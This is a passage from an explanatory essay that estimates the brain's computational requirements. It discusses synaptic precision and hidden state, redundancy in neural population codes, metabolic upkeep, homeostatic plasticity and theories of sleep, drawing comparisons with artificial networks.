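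*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained hundreds of models on increasing amounts of data, some of it random, and got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Random data has no patterns to generalise from, so a model can predict it only by memorising it, and the amount memorised stops growing when the model is full. The two studies tested different kinds of memory, which may explain the difference. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines their figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

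Estimates of a synapse's storage capacity run from 1 to 4.7 bits, which seems similar to the capacity of a language model parameter, though the two were measured differently. Researchers tested the language models by having them reproduce what they had learned, while the synapse figures come from the sizes of dendritic spines. Nobody has filled a known set of synapses with facts and counted how many an animal could recall.

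### Why low precision does not mean little computation

The number of additions depends on how many spikes synapses transmit, not on how many bits each synapse stores. A synapse that holds 4.7 bits still affects the receiving neuron each time it transmits a spike, so 10¹⁴ spikes per second through synapses still require about 10¹⁴ additions per second. Using four-bit instead of 32-bit strengths only makes each addition simpler.

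Low precision can greatly reduce the work in each operation. The simplest circuit for multiplying two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes 256 small steps for 16-bit numbers and 16 for four-bit ones. Addition benefits less, because its steps grow only in proportion to the number of bits. The running total also needs more precision than the numbers being added. A neuron that adds up 10,000 four-bit inputs can reach a total of 150,000, which takes 18 bits. Low precision also reduces the amount of data a chip has to move.

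A FLOP count doesn't reflect these savings, because it counts a 32-bit addition and a four-bit addition equally. If synapses are as imprecise as these measurements indicate, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could therefore run on simpler hardware than one would expect from that number.

Ternary weights can reduce the number of operations somewhat. Multiplying by −1, 0 or 1 means subtracting, doing nothing or adding, so suitable hardware can skip the zeros. The usual brain formula already includes additions but no multiplications and leaves out silent synapses.

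### State hidden behind the visible strength

A synapse may store information beyond its current strength. Two synapses of equal size could differ in how easily later experience changes them, and a snapshot of the spine might not show the difference. One piece of evidence is synaptic tagging and capture, which Bartol and colleagues describe. An input too weak to cause a lasting change on its own can still cause one if a stronger input reaches a neighbouring synapse within an hour. The weakly stimulated synapse must therefore keep some trace of its input in the meantime.

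Artificial networks also need hidden state while they learn. A single training step may change a weight by far less than the gap between two ternary values, and rounding would erase the change. So engineers usually keep a high-precision copy of each weight, add the small changes to that copy, and round it only to run the network. Adam, a widely used training method, also stores two running averages per weight. The network no longer needs the copies or the averages once training ends, but a brain never stops learning, so it can't discard its equivalent.

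Another reason theorists expect hidden state is that simple synapses forget quickly. In older models with continuous, unlimited strengths, new memories add to old ones and gradually blur them all. Real synapses have a minimum and maximum strength, and *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* explains that with these limits, new memories overwrite old ones.

Suppose a memory consists of setting N two-state synapses to particular values, and each synapse adopts its assigned value with probability q. Later memories overwrite it at the same rate. After t more memories, the strength of the original relative to random noise is

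SNR = √N × q × (1 − q)ᵗ

Fast learning conflicts with long retention. With 10,000 synapses and q = 1, a new memory's signal-to-noise ratio starts at 100, but the next memory erases the first. With q = 0.1, the ratio starts at 10 and falls to 1, where noise is as strong as the memory, after about 22 more memories. The longest lifetime is about 36 memories, at q = 0.027, but the ratio then starts at only 2.7.

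In 2013 Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli proved that this conflict is unavoidable for simple synapses. They considered synapses with two visible strengths and M internal states, under any rules for moving between the states. A memory's starting SNR can be at most √N, and its SNR summed over all later memories can be at most √N × (M − 1). For a synapse with only two states, that total is at most √N. A designer can spread it over a long time or concentrate it at the start, but can't raise it above √N. Extra internal states raise the limit on the total, even if the synapse still has only two visible strengths.

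### The Benna and Fusi model

In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a synapse that combines fast learning with long retention. They compared it to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the visible strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. Each further beaker is wider than the last and has a narrower tube, so its level changes more slowly. For beaker k, with level u, width C and tube size g,

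Cₖ × duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) − gₖ(uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

The first term is the flow from the previous beaker, and the second is the flow to the next. When learning changes a synapse, some of the change gradually passes into the deeper beakers. If later experiences disturb the first beaker, liquid flows back and partly restores its level.

If each beaker is twice as wide as the last and each tube half as large, the timescale quadruples at every step. A chain that starts at one second then needs only 16 variables to reach 34 years. A memory's strength falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is its age, far more slowly than the exponential decay in simple synapses. The number of memories a network can retain grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, instead of to its square root. Ignoring constant factors, the network of 10,000 synapses in the example above could retain roughly a thousand memories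 instead of 36.

Benna and Fusi's model shows what hidden variables could achieve, but nobody has identified such a chain of variables in a real synapse. In 2018 Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath gave artificial agents synapses based on this model, and the agents forgot less when they switched between tasks. Engineers can also limit forgetting in other ways, such as storing old examples and mixing them with new ones during training. A machine trained this way may not need complex synapses.

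Carlsmith roughly estimates that synapses of this kind would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as simple ones. The high end is about what a program would need if it updated 30 variables instead of one at every step, but the slow variables don't need frequent updates. If a program updates each variable a quarter as often as the one before it, the whole chain takes about 1.33 times as many updates as the first variable alone (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …). Extra arithmetic for the flows between beakers would raise the total, probably to a few times the computation a simple synapse needs.

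Even a factor of 30 would fit within Carlsmith's existing range if the basic learning rule takes one FLOP per spike, since he allows up to 100. If the rule takes the full 100, the same factor would raise learning to as much as 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, well above his upper figure. The result therefore depends on the basic rule, whose FLOPs per spike have to be estimated from other evidence. The extra memory is harder to avoid, because a program has to store every variable even if it rarely updates most of them. Sixteen variables of four bits each take 64 bits per synapse, or 800 to 8,000 terabytes for the whole brain.

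## How much do neurons duplicate one another's information?

The brain usually represents a quantity through the joint activity of many neurons, called a population code. In the visual cortex, for example, many neurons respond to moving edges, and each fires most for its own preferred direction. One neuron's firing rate isn't enough to identify the direction, because directions on either side of the preferred one produce the same rate. A group of neurons with different preferences can identify it.

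If the neurons in a group carry the same information, a machine could do the same job with fewer units. Each duplicate raises the usual estimate of the brain's computation in two ways, because it has its own inputs and adds inputs to the cells it contacts. The possible reduction depends on how much more information a whole population carries than a small sample of it.

### Why pooling helps only up to a point

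Suppose a brain area estimates a quantity by averaging N neurons, each with noise of standard deviation σ. Independent noise averages out, as it does when a neuron adds up many unreliable synapses, but shared noise does not. If the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging more neurons reduces their independent noise but not the noise they share. With a noise correlation of only 0.04, averaging any number of neurons reduces noise no more than averaging 25 independent ones (1/0.04).

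Measured correlations are about this small. *Three-dimensional mapping of microcircuit correlation structure* reports noise correlations for 15,000 pairs of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. The mean was 0.040 for pairs with preferred directions within 10° of each other, and 0.004 for pairs 80° to 100° apart. *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex* (Schulz, Sahani and Carandini, 2015) also found weaker correlations in anaesthetised cats between neurons that were far apart or differently tuned, and stronger correlations between neurons that fired faster.

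Shared noise could explain an old puzzle described in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* (Smith and Parker, 2021). Single neurons often detect a weak stimulus about as well as the whole animal does, although an animal that pooled many neurons with independent noise should do much better.

A plain average is rarely the best way to combine neurons, however. Suppose neuron A fires more when an edge tilts to the right and neuron B fires less. If shared noise raises both rates equally, subtracting B's rate from A's cancels the noise and keeps the signal. Even a neuron that doesn't respond to the tilt can help if it shares A's noise, because subtracting its activity from A's removes some of that noise. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) cites recordings from the retina and cortex in which particular patterns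 of noise correlation improved the code.

Now suppose noise in the eye makes the edge seem to tilt right by one degree. A fires more and B fires less, just as they would for a real tilt. Combining their responses cannot remove this error, and adding neurons with the same input only repeats it. *Information-limiting correlations* (Moreno-Bote and colleagues, 2014) concluded that only noise of this kind limits the information in a large population. For each pair of neurons, this noise produces a correlation proportional to the product of their slopes, where a slope is the change in a neuron's average response per unit change in the stimulus. Reducing other correlations does not necessarily add information. The harmful correlations are probably tiny and hidden among the rest, which makes them very hard to measure directly.

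### A formula for redundancy

Researchers look instead at how information grows with the number of neurons. The usual measure is linear Fisher information,

I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

where f′ is the list of the neurons' slopes and Σ is the table of their noise variances and covariances. If the neurons are independent, this is just the sum of each neuron's squared slope divided by its noise variance. The inverse, 1/I, is the variance of the best unbiased estimate of the stimulus that a weighted sum of the responses can give. Four times as much information therefore halves the typical error.

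If some noise is information-limiting, and each neuron would otherwise add an average amount c, the information in N neurons is

I_N = 1/(1/(cN) + 1/I∞)

where I∞ is the limit for an infinite population. The information at first grows almost in proportion to N and then levels off. Reaching a share x of the limit takes x/(1 − x) times as many neurons as reaching half of it.

| Share of the limit | Neurons needed, relative to half the limit |
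|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The last few per cent of precision takes most of the neurons, so how many neurons are redundant depends heavily on how much precision the brain needs.

Theory gives good reason to expect a limit on how much information a population of neurons can carry. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, point out that the cortex receives its input from a smaller population of neurons and inherits the noise in that input along with the signal. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* likewise argues that a large network fed by a much smaller one must be highly redundant, because it can't contain more information than it receives. These arguments don't show how large a population has to be before it approaches the limit.

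### Extrapolating from a few hundred neurons

*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) tested the formula in four mice. The mice watched faint stripes drift in one of eight directions for half a second at a time. Over 16 sessions, the researchers used two-photon imaging to record 273 to 386 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex. They then calculated how well groups of different sizes could distinguish directions 45° apart.

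Larger groups of neurons contained more information, but each added neuron contributed less than the one before. To find out whether shared noise was responsible, the researchers shuffled the order of the trials separately for each neuron, which keeps each neuron's responses but destroys the correlations between neurons. The shuffled data contained more information, and the information grew linearly with the number of neurons, so the correlations were reducing it.

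The recordings had far too few neurons to approach the limit, so Kafashan and colleagues estimated it by plotting 1/I_N against 1/N, which gives a straight line if the formula holds. The line's value at 1/N = 0 is 1/I∞. This value was above zero in every session, which implies a finite limit, and they estimated from the fits that reaching 95% of it would take tens of thousands of neurons. If the true number is 20,000, the formula implies that about 1,050 neurons would carry half the limiting information, and that an average recording of 329 neurons carried about 24% of the limit.

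The researchers considered a demanding case, in which an observer can tell apart directions that differ by 1° with 80% accuracy. This is finer than the thresholds of 6.6° to 40° reported in studies of mouse behaviour. Reaching 95% of the information in the 1° case would take about 48,000 neurons, or 7 to 17% of the 283,000 to 655,500 neurons in mouse primary visual cortex.

Not all of those neurons respond to the part of the visual field that the stripes covered. Kafashan and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons that do is between about one and ten times the number required, so their result is compatible with either almost no redundancy or substantial redundancy.

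The number of neurons required depends only weakly on how informative the stimulus is. In two other mice, higher-contrast stripes generally raised the estimated limit on information. If the limit tripled, a population large enough to capture 95% of the information at low contrast would still capture 93% at high contrast.

### Does the growth ever stop?

*Misfiring from jittery neurons sets fundamental limit on perception* (Hadhazy, 2020) describes a related experiment in which Oleg Rumyantsev and colleagues at Stanford recorded about 2,000 neurons at once in each mouse as it viewed two similar striped patterns. About 90% of the noise did not affect how well the neurons distinguished the patterns, but the remaining 10% limited it. Surya Ganguli, a senior author, said that the effect of correlated noise appears only at about 1,000 neurons. He suggested that a sensory prosthesis may need only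 about that many elements.

This figure and the tens of thousands of neurons that Kafashan and colleagues estimated can both fit the same curve. If a population reaches half its limit at 1,000 neurons, it reaches 95% of that limit at 19,000.

In 2021, Carsen Stringer and colleagues reported high-precision coding in much larger recordings of roughly 20,000 neurons. Kafashan and colleagues read an early version of the work as evidence that information does level off, though in larger populations than they had estimated. They suggest that Stringer's slower imaging, at 3 frames per second instead of 30, added recording noise that increased the population size at which information levelled off. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), however, write in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* that Stringer's study found no apparent levelling off within the recorded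 population, and that the limit came from extrapolating with a simple curve.

Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed these recordings, in which five mice viewed stripes at angles between 43° and 47°. They separated the noise into patterns, each a combination of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. Noise can limit information only if the variance of some patterns grows in proportion to the number of neurons, those patterns line up closely enough with the change in activity that the stimulus causes, and the weaker patterns carry little of the signal.

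The strongest noise patterns did grow in proportion to the population, and they partly lined up with the signal. The researchers measured this alignment with an exponent that is higher when the signal is more concentrated in the strongest noise patterns. In one mouse the exponent was 1.42, and the information would have had a limit only if it had exceeded 1.86. After correction for biases from the finite number of trials, the exponent averaged 1.26 across all five mice and the threshold averaged 1.91. The researchers concluded that the information keeps growing, though more slowly than the number of neurons, N. In the mouse with the exponent of 1.42, it grows roughly as N^0.52.

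The table compares what this rule and a fixed limit would imply for a visual cortex of 500,000 neurons. The third row uses the 48,000-neuron estimate from Kafashan and colleagues.

| How information grows | Gain from 20,000 to 500,000 neurons | Neurons needed for 95% of the information in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to N (independent noise) | 25-fold | 475,000 |
| As N^0.52 | 5.3-fold | about 450,000 |
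| Towards a limit, 95% of it at 48,000 | 1.1-fold | about 44,000 |

Under the second rule the code is redundant, because 25 times as many neurons provide only about five times as much information. But a machine could remove only about a tenth of the neurons without losing more than 5% of the information. Under the third rule, it could remove more than 90% of them and stay within the same 5% limit.

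Moosavi and colleagues have two good objections to the earlier evidence for a limit on information. They applied Rumyantsev's method, which keeps only a few patterns of activity, to simulated neurons whose information grows without limit. The method wrongly showed the information levelling off. They also note that a curve with a limit can fit a finite recording very well even if no limit exists. Kafashan and colleagues accept that their data can't exclude further growth in larger populations.

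The reanalysis also depends on extrapolation, because Moosavi and colleagues estimated the alignment exponent from groups of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons and assumed that the same pattern continues in much larger ones. They acknowledge that the information can't grow forever, because the retina supplies only a finite amount. The experiments consistently show that neurons in the mouse visual cortex share a lot of information about the direction or angle of stripes, but they don't settle whether hundreds of thousands of neurons are much more informative than tens of thousands.

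### Evidence from animals making decisions

Smith and Parker recorded from two macaques while the animals judged depth, whereas the mice in these imaging studies were not making decisions about the stripes. The monkeys saw four patches of dots and had to look at the one that suddenly moved nearer or farther away. Within each of two visual areas, V1 and V4, neurons that preferred similar depths had stronger noise correlations on a timescale of 20 to 30 milliseconds, a pattern that can limit information. Changes in these correlations just before the patch moved were associated with how accurately the monkeys responded.

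Correlations between the two areas were slower, lasting 100 milliseconds or more, and were weaker for neurons with similar preferences. Smith and Parker suggest that combining signals across areas keeps the harmful noise from building up at each stage. They recorded only a few dozen neurons per area in each session, so the study provides evidence of harmful correlations but can't show where information levels off.

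Animals' choices also suggest a limit. When a monkey judges the same stimulus many times, the activity of some single neurons partly predicts its answer. If the brain combines its neurons' signals optimally, the correlation between a neuron's activity and the choice should equal the animal's threshold (the smallest change it can detect) divided by the neuron's. For example, if the animal's threshold is 5° and the neuron's is 25°, the correlation is 0.2. In a very large population of neurons with independent noise, the animal's threshold would be far below any single neuron's, and these correlations would be too small to measure.

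Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues argue that if information grows without limit as neurons are added, the large correlations between neural activity and choice in some experiments are possible only if the brain uses the noisiest part of the activity and wastes nearly all the rest. That seems unlikely, but they could not exclude it, because noise models with and without a limit on information both fitted their data from monkeys judging which way they were heading. The correlations are also not always large. Kafashan and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 7% of neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys had a significant correlation with choice.

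### How many independent patterns does a population have?

Another way to look for duplication is to measure the dimensionality of neural activity, which is the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. If 100 neurons always rise and fall together, one number describes them all, so the dimensionality is one, whereas it is 100 if they all vary separately. The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the pattern that accounts for the most variance, then repeats this for the variance that remains. Researchers often count how many patterns account for a set share of the variance, such as 90%.

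Some studies, which Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar drew on in 2017, find that about ten variables describe most of the activity in a local group of neurons. If this held generally, a machine might replace thousands of neurons with ten numbers. But Moosavi and colleagues cite mouse recordings in which the number of reliable dimensions kept growing as the number of neurons rose to about a million.

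Much of the difference comes from how researchers run the experiments. A simple task can produce only a few distinct patterns. If an animal sees eight stimuli and the researchers average its responses to each, the averages can differ along at most seven dimensions, however many neurons they record. The measured dimensionality also can't exceed the number of neurons recorded or the number of separate moments in the recording. Short recordings miss weak patterns because distinguishing them from chance takes many repetitions. Kafashan and colleagues note that estimating noise correlations precisely takes about as many repetitions of a stimulus as there are neurons.

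The number of dimensions a researcher reports also depends on the cutoff for how much of the variance the patterns must account for. Suppose the variance of the nth strongest pattern is proportional to 1/n^1.18, which is close to the slope that Moosavi and colleagues found for the strongest noise patterns. In a recording of 100 neurons, about 45 patterns account for 90% of the variance. With 10,000 neurons it takes about 1,100 patterns, and with a million about 12,000. But the ten strongest patterns still account for about half of the variance among 10,000 neurons, so a researcher who used a 50% cutoff would report about ten dimensions instead of 1,100.

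Weak patterns can also carry useful information. In the recordings by Kafashan and colleagues, the strongest 38% of the patterns accounted for 90% of the noise variance but only 59% of the information about the direction of the stripes. Capturing 90% of the information took 87% of the patterns. A machine that reproduced only the strongest patterns would therefore lose much of what the neurons represent.

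Even when neural activity is high-dimensional, some of the dimensions may be unnecessary for a given task. Some of the activity in the visual cortex reflects movements of the face and body, and a machine that only had to recognise images could leave that out. Low-dimensional activity can still involve a complex computation, because even ten variables can take many operations to update if each depends on the others in a complicated way.

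### What a machine could save

If a brain held ten interchangeable copies of every neuron, merging the copies would reduce the number of neurons tenfold and the number of connections up to a hundredfold, because the 100 connections between two sets of ten copies would become one. The synaptic part of Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would then fall to as little as 10¹³. However, a tenfold surplus is the upper end of what Kafashan and colleagues found, and they measured it for only one feature of one stimulus in one area of the mouse brain.

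The neurons did not all carry the same information. When the researchers chose the most useful neurons for distinguishing one pair of directions, about 30% of the recorded cells contained 90% of the information about that pair. The same cells contained only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair. No single selection for all directions did significantly better than a random one. Kafashan and colleagues expect the same problem with natural images, where a small group of neurons might distinguish two particular images but fail on others.

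The visual cortex also represents position, contrast, depth and much else. Two neurons that duplicate each other's information about direction may convey different information about position. A machine that kept only enough neurons to represent direction could lose information that an animal needs.

On the other hand, a machine can represent a single quantity much more compactly than neurons can. A nine-bit number can label 512 directions, more than enough to specify one to the nearest degree. The estimate for similar precision is 48,000 neurons, so much of that population could go to representing the value reliably. But the machine still has to work out the direction from the image, however compactly it stores the answer.

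Some duplication exists because neurons are slow. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 Hz for one stimulus and 12 Hz for another. In a tenth of a second, it fires about one spike in either case, so its spike count is nearly useless for telling them apart. A hundred such neurons with independent noise fire about 100 spikes for one stimulus and 120 for the other, give or take about 10, so their total count distinguishes the stimuli fairly well. A single neuron would need ten seconds to do the same. A digital machine can send the number 10 or 12 in one step, so it doesn't need this redundancy.

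Copies can also protect the brain against the loss of cells. A computer can get similar protection by storing a backup of its weights, without running duplicate units all the time.

Redundancy that helps learning is harder to remove. A large population provides many combinations of signals, which may make it easier for a neuron that learns by adjusting its own synapses to find a useful combination. Similarly, in 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that some artificial networks for image recognition contained smaller networks, often 10 to 20% of the original size, that could learn the task as well as the full network. But they found the smaller networks by first training the large ones. Removing redundancy may therefore save more computation in running a trained system than in training it.

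## How much of the brain's work is upkeep?

The brain uses resources to maintain itself as well as to process information. A computer can lose power for a month and then resume a calculation from saved data, but nerve endings stop working within minutes without fuel. Neurons also constantly rebuild themselves from new molecules. If upkeep accounts for much of the brain's activity, a machine might need less activity to do the same thinking. But removing upkeep lowers an estimate of the brain's computation only if the estimate included it.

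### What living tissue has to maintain

A neuron has to keep pumping out sodium even when it isn't firing, and it has to replace its proteins. In *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (2018) fed mice a heavy form of lysine, one of the building blocks of proteins, for 5, 14 or 21 days. Newly made proteins contained the heavy lysine, which showed how quickly the brain was replacing old ones. Most proteins in the cortex had half-lives of 3 to 13 days. The receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, had half-lives of about 9 to 10 days. Only about 11% of them would remain after a month, so a memory that lasts for years has to persist even though nearly all of these receptors are replaced.

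Vesicles use energy even between spikes. A pump fills each one with protons, which help to load it with transmitter. Pulido and Ryan (2021), in *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden*, found that the protons constantly leak out, so the pump has to keep running. In cultured neurons, this accounted for up to 44% of a resting nerve ending's energy use. They measured only about 3,100 ATP molecules per second in each nerve ending. At that rate, the leak would account for less than 1% of the neocortex's energy use in Lennie's budget, although Pulido and Ryan expect the total burden on the brain to be substantial.

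### How much energy upkeep takes

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives separate energy budgets for grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, and white matter, which is mainly long-distance axons. Housekeeping here means maintenance other than sustaining resting potentials.

| Use of energy | Grey matter | White matter |
|---|---|---|
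| Signalling | 70% | 18% |
| Resting potentials | 20% | 58% |
| Housekeeping | 11% | 24% |

Other estimates differ widely. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) puts non-signalling energy at a quarter of signalling energy, or 20% of the total. Pulido and Ryan note that the brain still uses a third to a half as much fuel when its electrical activity is suppressed. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in living animals in which blocking the sodium pump left about 45% of energy use. Blocking the pump also removes the energy needed for resting potentials, so the 45% corresponds to the table's 11% for housekeeping but is about four times as large.

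To find out where this energy goes, Engl and colleagues kept slices of hippocampus from 10-day-old rats alive, blocked one process at a time with drugs, and measured the fall in oxygen use. Oxygen use fell by 25% when they blocked the turnover of actin and by 22% when they blocked the turnover of microtubules, both of which form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. It fell by 18% when they blocked the production of fats and proteins together, but blocking protein production alone had no measurable effect. Replacing most proteins every week or two therefore seems to take little energy.

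These percentages are probably too high for a living brain. The neurons in the slices barely fired, and the tissue used only about a quarter as much oxygen as the brain of an anaesthetised rat. If the absolute amounts were the same in both, the three figures would add up to 17% of the living brain's energy use instead of 65%. The rats were also at an age when neurons are still growing and forming many new synapses.

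### Why hard thinking takes little extra energy

Goal-directed thought raises the brain's energy use by roughly 5%, or less than one watt. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) reports that whole-brain measurements range from no significant change to an increase of about 10%. Decreases in some regions can offset larger increases in another. In a laboratory test, professional chess players used no more energy during a match than while sitting at rest.

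A person at rest still sees, hears, remembers and daydreams, so the 5% gap in the brain's energy use between rest and a task is a difference between two kinds of mental activity. It doesn't show that the other 95% goes to upkeep. Signalling uses most of the energy in grey matter at rest. Some of that signalling may support the same sort of computation that a task requires, and measurements of energy use can't separate it from upkeep.

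Some background spikes may be a form of upkeep. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* cites evidence that neurons probably need to fire spontaneously to prevent a build-up of reactive oxygen compounds, which can poison them. Jamadar and colleagues describe a different explanation, based on an information-theoretic analysis of recordings, that a quieter brain would use less energy but respond sluggishly when a task began. A machine could omit spikes that only protect the cell, and it might also be able to omit those that keep the brain ready if its components can start at full speed.

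### Keeping activity in range

Neurons also have to regulate their own learning. In many models of learning, a synapse strengthens when its input helps make the receiving neuron fire. The stronger synapse then makes the neuron more likely to fire, which strengthens the synapse again. If each round increased its strength by 1%, the synapse would be 2.7 times as strong after 100 rounds and about 21,000 times as strong after 1,000. Real synapses have a maximum strength, so without regulation many would reach it and stay there, and the neuron would respond to almost everything. A neuron whose inputs grew too weak could stop firing and stop learning.

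Homeostatic plasticity counteracts this by slowly returning a neuron's activity to a working range. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues demonstrated one form of it in cortical neurons grown in a dish. They blocked the neurons' activity for a prolonged period and then measured miniature currents, the small responses to single vesicles that synapses release without a spike. The currents had grown larger, which meant that the synapses had become stronger. When the researchers instead blocked inhibition, the neurons fired faster at first, but over 48 hours the miniature currents shrank and firing rates returned almost to normal.

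Each synapse appeared to change in proportion to its original strength. Scaling synapses with strengths of 1, 2 and 4 by 1.5, for example, gives 1.5, 3 and 6. This changes the neuron's overall sensitivity but preserves the relative strengths that learning has produced.

Later experiments on cultured neurons measured increases of similar size. In *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* (2015), miniature currents grew by 47% after 24 hours without spikes. In *Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors* (2014), they grew by 42% after 48 hours. The 2015 study also tested a drug that blocks glutamate receptors but reduces spiking only moderately. The currents still grew by 43%, so the neurons seem to have been responding to the loss of incoming signals rather than the loss of their own spikes. *GABAergic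 synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* (2024) found that scaling at inhibitory synapses does depend on spiking.

Other experiments fit simple scaling less well. *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* (2007) blocked activity in the hippocampus of living adult rats for two days. The miniature currents stayed the same size but became more frequent, with the average gap between them falling from 3.1 to 1.7 seconds, which suggests a change on the sending side of the synapse. In *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity* (2022), cultured synapses grew stronger, but not all by the same factor. If that happens in living brains, scaling could alter what a neuron has learned as well as its sensitivity.

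Scaling may also be too slow to control learning by itself. Synapses can strengthen within minutes, while scaling takes hours or days. Friedemann Zenke, Wulfram Gerstner and Surya Ganguli argued in 2017 that the brain must therefore have faster stabilising mechanisms too.

Reproducing slow scaling would take very little computation. Multiplying each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic strengths by a correction factor once an hour takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate. If all of a neuron's synapses scale together, a program can store one factor per neuron and use far less computation.

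### Does sleep weaken synapses?

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose that sleep provides a similar correction across much of the brain. According to their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, learning makes synapses stronger on average during the day, and sleep weakens them again. *Sleep and protein synthesis-dependent synaptic plasticity* (2014) lists the proposed benefits: recent memories stand out more clearly from noise, synapses regain room to strengthen, and the brain saves the energy it would need to maintain large synapses.

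The main anatomical evidence comes from electron microscopy. In *Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake*, Luisa de Vivo and colleagues reconstructed about 8,400 spines from the motor and sensory cortex of month-old mice. The area of contact between axon and spine was 18% smaller in mice that had mostly slept for the previous six to eight hours than in mice that had been awake, whether they had stayed up by themselves or been kept awake. The small and medium contacts, about 80% of the total, shrank in proportion to their size, while the largest did not shrink. The number of synapses did not change significantly.

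*Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* (2017), a review, puts the reduction in synapse size after sleep at about 10 to 15% and calls it small. The study that measured this reduction also had to compare different animals, because electron microscopy requires dead tissue, and it measured the size of synapses instead of their strength. In *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure*, Cirelli and Tononi (2020) report smaller synaptic contacts after sleep in further studies from their laboratory, although the details differed between the cortex and the hippocampus.

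Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can count the synapses on the same living neuron repeatedly. In 2024 Anya Suppermpool, Jason Rihel and colleagues did this over several periods of sleep and waking. Neurons gained synapses while the fish were awake and lost them during sleep, but the pattern varied between types of neuron. The loss was greatest after the fish had been kept awake and smallest in the second half of an undisturbed night. Sleep alone did not always reduce the number of synapses, because well-rested fish put to sleep with drugs did not lose synapses unless the researchers also altered the chemical signals involved in sleepiness and arousal.

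Newer work suggests that the two sides of a synapse can change in opposite directions. In *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density*, a July 2026 study of mice, spine density fell during sleep while levels of a vesicle protein rose. Sleep deprivation had the opposite effects. A 2025 preprint by Yifan Wu and colleagues reports that release probability falls during prolonged waking. If waking lowers release probability but adds release sites or makes each release more effective, a connection's average strength could rise, fall or stay the same, and spine size alone would not fully show how sleep changes the signal.

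### Rebuilding and replay

A rival account holds that sleep actively strengthens selected memories. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that rat hippocampal neurons that had fired together during exploration tended to fire together again during later sleep. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical stimulation to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which most of this replay occurs. These rats then learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other times. This experiment is stronger evidence than the recordings alone, although the stimulation may have disrupted more than replay.

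Sleep can also add synapses. Guang Yang and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice grew more new spines on certain dendrites if they slept after learning to run on a rotating rod. But *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* describes earlier work by Yang and Wen-Biao Gan in which spine density fell by about 5% over two hours of sleep and rose by about 5% over two hours of sleep deprivation. These results are compatible if sleep weakens or removes many synapses while building up a smaller number that store something recently learned.

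In the October 2026 preprint *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration*, Díaz Cisternas proposes that the underlying purpose of sleep is recalibration. The paper compares the brain to an analog computer, whose components gradually drift from their correct settings. Neural activity uses up vesicles and wears out proteins faster than a waking brain can restore them, which changes how neurons respond. Díaz Cisternas argues that because neurons depend on one another's signals, the brain has to recalibrate them together, while it is cut off from most sensory input.

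The preprint presents a theory and no new data. It predicts that the need for sleep grows with the amount of work a circuit has done, not just with time awake. Evidence for this would support the link between activity and wear, but the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis could make a similar prediction, because learning also increases with activity. If wear is the main reason for sleep, digital hardware has no equivalent need, because calculating does not noticeably change its components. A machine that learns might need something similar if the main reason is replay.

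### Memories in changing tissue

The neurons that represent something can change even when an animal's behaviour does not, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In 2017 Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues found that the neurons active in the mouse parietal cortex during a maze task changed over several weeks, although the mice continued to perform the task well. In 2021 Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues trained a simple program to identify smells from the first day's activity in the mouse olfactory cortex. A month later, the neurons still distinguished smells, but the program did little better than chance. Drift slowed when the mice encountered the same smell every day and sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

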